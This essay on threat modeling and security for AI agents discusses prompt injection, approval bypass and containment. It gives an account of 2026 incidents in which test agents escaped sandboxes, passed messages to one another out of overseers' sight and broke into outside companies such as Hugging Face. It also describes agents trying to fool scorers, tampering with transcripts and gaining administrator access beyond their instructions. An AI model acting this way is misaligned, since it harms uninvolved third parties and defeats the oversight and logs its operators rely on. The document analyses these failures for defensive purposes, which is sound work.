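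- **Shutdown mechanisms** that stop a system safely when something goes wrong.

It promised practical advice on all six "in the coming months". The red team's update to its taxonomy that June covers some of the same topics, with detailed advice on agent identity and on protecting the information an agent accumulates, but its announcement doesn't mention the SDL.

Text mixes freely inside the model, but engineers can still put a boundary between the model and its tools, so Microsoft overstates how completely the boundaries have disappeared. Google's policy engine sits at that boundary, and CaMeL creates another between its two models. The right amount of trust now depends on what the agent has read. It may be right to give an email assistant the user's full authority until it opens a stranger's message, and much less after that.

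An ordinary data flow diagram doesn't show this, because it shows where data can go but not what has already gone there. The NCSC's rule on dropping privileges and CaMeL's labels are two ways to make permissions depend on what the agent has read. Both require the software around the model to keep a reliable record of where text came from. Keeping that record is more work than drawing a line on a diagram, but security engineers know how to do this kind of work.

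### Extending STRIDE to agents

Other researchers have tried to update the checklist that engineers apply to those diagrams. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE and similar methods don't cover an agent's reasoning and can't follow a threat through the agent's planning, memory and tools. It instead applies MAESTRO, a framework that examines an agent layer by layer, to a network-monitoring system.

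*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat categories and adds a seventh, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and interference with the agent's reasoning. The new category would prompt a team to ask whether its assistant might follow instructions in a stranger's email.

The new category overlaps with the others, though, because it covers methods of attack while they cover results. If an injected email makes an assistant leak a contract, the team would have to record both an agent-specific attack and information disclosure. The double entry is a minor inconvenience if the new category helps the team notice an attack it would otherwise miss.

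Bandara and colleagues also trained AI models to find threats in diagrams. They used about 1,200 software-generated examples and set aside a sixth for testing. Good results on such examples show that the models learned to reproduce the labels, not that they would find flaws in a real product. A component missing from a diagram would also be as invisible to the models as it is to a human reviewer.

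*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but changes their meaning. Tampering now includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The second comparison is as strained as some of those in Microsoft's 2019 threat modeling guide. The paper's suggestion to mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram is more useful. Reviewers who see the label at least know not to treat a model's judgment as a firm barrier, though they still have to decide what to put behind it.

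### Approval as the last check

The designs that protect agents best still leave the hardest decisions to the user. Google's policy engine prompts the user about actions that its rules can't settle, and CaMeL may do the same for an unfamiliar address. If the user approves a malicious action without reading the prompt, the attack succeeds even though the software worked as designed.

Software companies had good reason to expect this. Bryan and colleagues had cited cookie banners and repeated login requests, where a person's "yes" may not reflect what they want. Kern had described a similar problem with browser warnings. Careful users can be caught out too. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged.

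In June 2026 Microsoft's red team updated its taxonomy after a year of testing agents already in use. According to Microsoft, bypassing human approval was the weakness its testers exploited most consistently. The announcement describes the frequency as very high but doesn't give rates or the number of agents tested. The results show that professional attackers can often bypass approval, but not how often criminals do.

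The finding is still more persuasive than the 2025 warning, which was largely a prediction. Approval also fails differently from the other two assumptions. Nothing about language models prevents a person from checking an email's recipient, so better design should be able to help.

### Seven additions to the taxonomy

The red team also added seven failure modes. The last column of the table below compares them with older security problems. Microsoft itself compares agentic supply chain compromise with traditional supply-chain attacks, and inter-agent trust escalation with the confused deputy. The other comparisons are interpretations.

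| New failure mode | What happens | Older problem it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behavior | Supply-chain attack |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards another goal | Confused deputy |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another believes it | Confused deputy; spoofing |
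| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent | Phishing, aimed at software |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session distorts the agent's later decisions | Tampering |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that agents place in the protocols connecting them to tools | Spoofing; tampering |
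| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its system instructions or its rules for requesting approval | Information disclosure |

Session context contamination is the clearest evidence that trust boundaries move. Microsoft reports that it was hard to detect because no single step looked suspicious and most of the systems weren't set up for staff to examine the whole session. A review that checks each data flow separately could easily miss it too.

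All seven additions involve an attacker. The announcement says that testing confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and disproved others, but it doesn't identify the disproved ones. Knowing them would help a team with limited time decide which of the original 27 failures to worry about less.

### Repairing the approval step

Microsoft proposes changes to how agents ask for approval. The system should break a complicated action into its parts before showing it to the user. It should write the request from the commands the agent is about to run, not from the agent's description of them. Ordinary rules, not the model's judgment, should determine when the system asks for approval. Staff should watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

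Writing the approval request from the agent's actual commands is probably the most valuable of these changes. In one of the 2025 taxonomy's examples, an agent asked for permission to send an email without telling the user who would receive it. Software could display the recipient and the attachment from the command itself, so a misleading explanation from the agent wouldn't matter. This would help the user catch an email addressed to the wrong person by mistake as well as one addressed to a thief.

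Breaking actions into parts can mean more questions for the user. To compensate, Microsoft wants stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do a lot of damage. Tallam and Miller had suggested a similar scheme for CaMeL. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check of where the data came from, but would ask for light confirmation before moving a file if some of the information was untrusted, and would need stronger approval to send money. Matching approval to risk seems more realistic than Google's SAIF 2.0 advice to seek approval for any action that changes the user's data.

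Even so, somebody has to decide which actions belong in which tier. Sending an email can be trivial or disastrous depending on its contents, and nobody can take it back. If every email goes in the strictest tier, people who use an assistant to answer mail will soon click "yes" out of habit. Approval probably works best for rare actions with an obvious effect, such as deleting a database, where the user has a reason to pay attention.

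### Older rules that held up

Least privilege did well in tests where engineers could predict what an agent would need. Progent, a modern version of the rule, restricts which actions an agent may take. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that it kept the attack success rate to about 8 per cent or less on all five models, while task completion fell by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. On more open-ended tasks, however, it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 47 per cent to 7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37 per cent to 2 per cent. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule depends on somebody knowing in advance what the task requires, and nobody does when the request is open-ended.

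Supply-chain checks have become more important. Microsoft reports that 99 catalogued vulnerabilities were published in 2025 for software related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Shostack had predicted that many developers using MCP would handle security badly. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, came out in January 2026, and its marketplace soon contained 336 malicious plugins.

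Microsoft's remedies would be familiar to users of SLSA, Google's framework for tracing where software came from. Microsoft advises companies to list every component of an agent, verify the origin of its plugins and MCP servers before installing them, and pin their versions so that suppliers can't change them unnoticed. The new advice is to treat a tool's written description as code, because an agent may act on it. A signature can show who wrote the description and whether anyone has altered it, but someone still has to read it for hidden instructions. Scanners that look for these instructions have the same difficulties as other prompt filters.

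Verified identity is also still useful. Microsoft wants agents to prove who they are with cryptographic credentials, and warns against trusting an agent because of its place in a workflow or the role it claims. Google applied the same reasoning to laptops in BeyondCorp, when it stopped trusting them for being on the office network. Credentials would stop a malicious agent from posing as the one that checks outgoing mail, but they wouldn't help if the real checking agent had been misled by a stranger's email, because its credentials would still be valid.

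## 2026: harm that begins with the agent itself

The researchers who tested agents' defenses in late 2025 and early 2026 mostly acted as attackers. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets, without any outsider tricking them into it. Hugging Face neither owned nor used the agents.

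The incident supports a wider complaint about the security tradition, that engineers who have learned to look for outside attackers may overlook harm an agent does unprompted and may forget about people who never chose to use it. The 2025 guidance does mention such harm, since Microsoft's "excessive agency" and Google's "rogue actions" both include cases with no attacker, but the two documents analyze some kinds of harm much more fully than others.

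### What the 2025 guidance covers

Microsoft's list has 27 failures, and 13 of them involve no attacker in the sample scenarios that Bryan and colleagues give. Most of the 13 are mistakes, design faults or slow harms. Only two come close to an agent that pursues its task at other people's expense. In one, a personnel agent dismisses an employee, and in the other, a laboratory agent puts its experiment ahead of the people in the room.

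Díaz and colleagues at Google name three causes of rogue actions, two of which don't require an attacker, but all their examples of data disclosure involve an attacker. They also write that their layered defenses should reduce harmful outcomes, "particularly rogue actions stemming from prompt injection".

The controls focus less on attacks than the lists of dangers do. Only one of Microsoft's seven headings, the one on prompt injection, deals solely with attacks. Of Google's three model-based techniques, adversarial training and guard models target attacks, but plan checks can catch any plan likely to end badly. Díaz and colleagues also suggest that developers ask how an agent handles conflicting goals and whether it can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

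Outsiders get much less attention. Bryan and colleagues define an effect called "impact outside intended environment", which can occur with or without an attacker, but they don't list it for any of the ten failures whose effects they give. They list "user harm" for nine of them. The victims in their scenarios are the agent's users, the organisation that runs it or that organisation's staff.

Díaz and colleagues describe their two main risks as risks that agents pose to users. They want an agent's powers to match its purpose and "its controlling user's risk tolerance", but a user may happily accept a risk that falls on somebody else.

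This omission mattered less for ordinary software. A mail program usually harmed strangers only after an attacker had taken it over, so protecting its owner also protected them. An agent can harm strangers while still working for its owner.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified flaw to break into software. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

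The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying messages and transcripts.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also used an account belonging to a customer of another company to store material, and broke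 into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

METR's findings contradict early reporting on the agents' intentions. Early reports held that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not have considered their work cheating.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal answers. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. Agents with such tasks soon found other ways to produce the flags. But they expected the scoring software to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on that check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

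The agents also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. They joined in because they expected the research to be useful to the other agents and were generally inclined to help them. The incident is therefore very different from the email to the wrong Mike.

METR's investigators couldn't read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They admit that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. But in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR quotes their reasoning to support its version.

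### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages that drew in other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI also found similar behavior during training when agents were doing ordinary tasks rather than hacking software. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't reach the Google Drive files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal server to get them. Another had to publish a post on a mock social network with a particular update time. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator privileges on the machine and changed it.

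In cases like these, training rewarded the model for completing the task, which encouraged it to behave this way again. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. This behavior is a form of reward hacking, which Microsoft had listed in 2019 but left out of its bug bar and threat modeling guide.

### A sandbox with a way out

OpenAI had nominally followed the rule of isolation, since the agents had no direct connection to the internet. But they could reach a server that they used to install software packages, and that server could fetch material from outside. The agents exploited flaws in the server to make it send requests on their behalf, turning it into a confused deputy.

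OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for this server. Agents used that login to leave their first messages, and later to gain administrator powers. Under least privilege, each agent would have had its own login with fewer permissions, or there would have been no such server. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment.

Staff had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

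| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it became unavailable | Took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the known flaws |
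| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | Had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Next detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

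Staff treated the early July break-in largely as a fault in the server. They repaired the fault and reported it to the server's developer, as good security practice requires. But they let the agents run again two days later, and OpenAI would hardly have given a human intruder access again that quickly. The agents were still trying to get around the scorer, and they soon found another flaw.

### Anthropic's three breaches

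After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported finding three, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organisations. Each began with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model looks for hidden data by breaking into a practice target. The exercises involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

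*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a configuration error had left the internet available to the models. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not to any attempt by the models to escape. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*, one model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, where it stayed for about an hour.

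An existing security rule would almost certainly have prevented all three breaches. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but nobody checked this well enough. Anthropic's case was therefore a simpler failure than OpenAI's, where the agents had to defeat real barriers.

The failure also went unnoticed for months. The earliest incidents took place in April, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and planned stronger containment, more transcript monitoring and closer oversight of its partners' test environments.

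### The case for containment

A barrier works the same way whether an attacker or the agent itself causes the harmful action, which is a good answer to the complaint that security engineers think too much about attackers. Google's spending limit, for example, would also stop a purchase that the agent initiated on its own. Díaz and colleagues wanted their boundaries to hold even when an agent's reasoning had become "compromised or misaligned".

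Software security engineering had always dealt with insiders as well as outsiders. In 1972, Anderson's panel planned for a hostile authorized user, which is a fair description of OpenAI's agents. Microsoft and Google had also long worried about rogue administrators and careless colleagues.

Engineers can also test containment. They can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection, but nobody has a comparable way to establish that a model will never look for one. A company that wanted to understand its models' motives before limiting their access would have to wait a long time.

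OpenAI drew much the same lesson from its own incident, writing that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". Many of its repairs are conventional, and most would have been familiar to Saltzer and Schroeder. For example, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't be enough for the code to escape.

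### What containment leaves out

Containment is less reliable when the contained agent can look for flaws in it. OpenAI's agents exploited several previously unknown flaws and shared what they learned. One agent might risk failing its own task to run an experiment for the others. A policy engine that checks every proposed purchase gives little protection against an agent that can rewrite the engine. Anderson had required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, but he was thinking of human programmers working at human speed.

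Records are exposed to the same danger. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Google's principle that people must be able to observe an agent's actions depends on logs that the agent can't change.

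Companies also can't isolate a useful agent from the internet as they can a test. An email assistant, for example, has to write to people. Suppose a user asks her agent to get a table for Saturday, and it books ten restaurants so that she can choose later. Each booking is within the agent's permissions and the user is happy, but nine restaurants each lose an evening's business from a table. A simple rule against multiple bookings would prevent this, but somebody would have to think of the restaurants first, and a threat model that covers only harm to the user and the owner won't prompt anyone to do so.

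Most importantly, the reason for an agent's behavior affects what its owner should do next. A company can block a known flaw without understanding the agent's motives, but OpenAI's experience in July showed that this achieves little if agents still have a reason to look for another. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of that reason, and training that stopped rewarding agents for going out of bounds might have done so too. A team that thought only about restricting access would be unlikely to suggest either measure.

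OpenAI has some evidence that such measures help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are OpenAI's own, made in hindsight. Models might also learn to hide their reasoning if training punished them for what they wrote. Still, the findings suggest that companies should work on agents' behavior as well as on containing them.

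Root causes are also the hardest part for outsiders to check. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that independent investigators should establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

Third parties have the least protection. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. It then reported it to the police and announced it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. User approval and private logs, which both 2025 documents recommend, do not help a company in this position. It needs a way to find out whose agent it is dealing with, somebody who can stop the agent,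 and a clear rule about who pays for the damage.

### Guidance with other roots

If the security tradition caused these gaps, guidance from other traditions should have fewer of them. Three documents from companies that develop frontier models allow a rough comparison, because they draw more on AI policy and alignment research than on software security.

In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which proposes seven practices and discusses how to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user. A security engineer would recognize most of the seven: limit the agent's actions and require approval for important ones, make its activity understandable, monitor that activity automatically, make the agent traceable to somebody, and keep the ability to shut it down.

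Another practice is to judge whether an agent is suitable for a task before using it. Microsoft and Google mostly take the task as given and ask how to make the agent safe. Asking about suitability could have helped at OpenAI, because ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The manager with the personnel agent could sensibly ask the same question, and might decide that software should not handle dismissals.

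Shavit and colleagues also address harm to outsiders more clearly. They argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, whoever suffers it. They warn that many agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at once. The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case, since METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to a single model.

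Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, appeared in April 2025, a month before Google's paper on agents. It treats misalignment as a separate risk from misuse, mistakes and problems that arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Its definition of misalignment, which requires the system to cause harm knowingly, fits the OpenAI agents much better than the one in Google's agent paper.

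Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train and supervise the model so that it doesn't become misaligned. The second, which comes directly from computer security, is to assume that the first has failed, treat the model like an untrusted insider, and rely on monitoring and access controls. The main difference from the agent guidance is that Shah and colleagues count the model itself as a possible attacker. Microsoft's threat modelers could do the same without changing their method, since they already write down who might exploit each weakness.

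Anthropic published its framework for safe and trustworthy agents in August 2025. Its principles are human control, transparency, alignment with people's expectations, privacy and security. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, can read files by default but must ask before changing them, which combines least privilege with user approval. The framework's section on alignment covers agents that do more than their users wanted. For example, an agent asked to organise someone's files might delete apparent duplicates and rearrange all the folders. Like the Microsoft and Google documents, the framework mostly concerns the agent's own users.

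All three documents recommend limited access, monitoring and human control, though none starts from STRIDE or the Security Development Lifecycle. This suggests that the rules are fairly obvious responses to a machine that acts on its own, though the writers surely knew some computer security too. The field they started from seems to have influenced which questions they asked first more than which rules they recommended. Those who started from policy asked who should be responsible for the harm and whether to use an agent at all, while those who started from alignment asked what the model might be trying to do.

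Comparing the two papers can't show whether they differ because they came from different fields or because they had different purposes. Google's May paper was for people building products with the models of 2025, while Shah and colleagues were writing about much more capable systems that might do severe harm. Google could draw on expertise in both fields, so it may have left deliberate misbehavior out of the shorter paper because the risk seemed remote at the time, though it no longer did fourteen months later.

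A better list of questions also didn't prevent the incidents. The two companies whose agents broke into other organisations had both published guidance from outside the security tradition. OpenAI's 2023 paper recommended that people always be able to interrupt an agent. In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents attacking an internal server and advised that the test could continue. In August, the company was still building tools to stop such tests everywhere at once.
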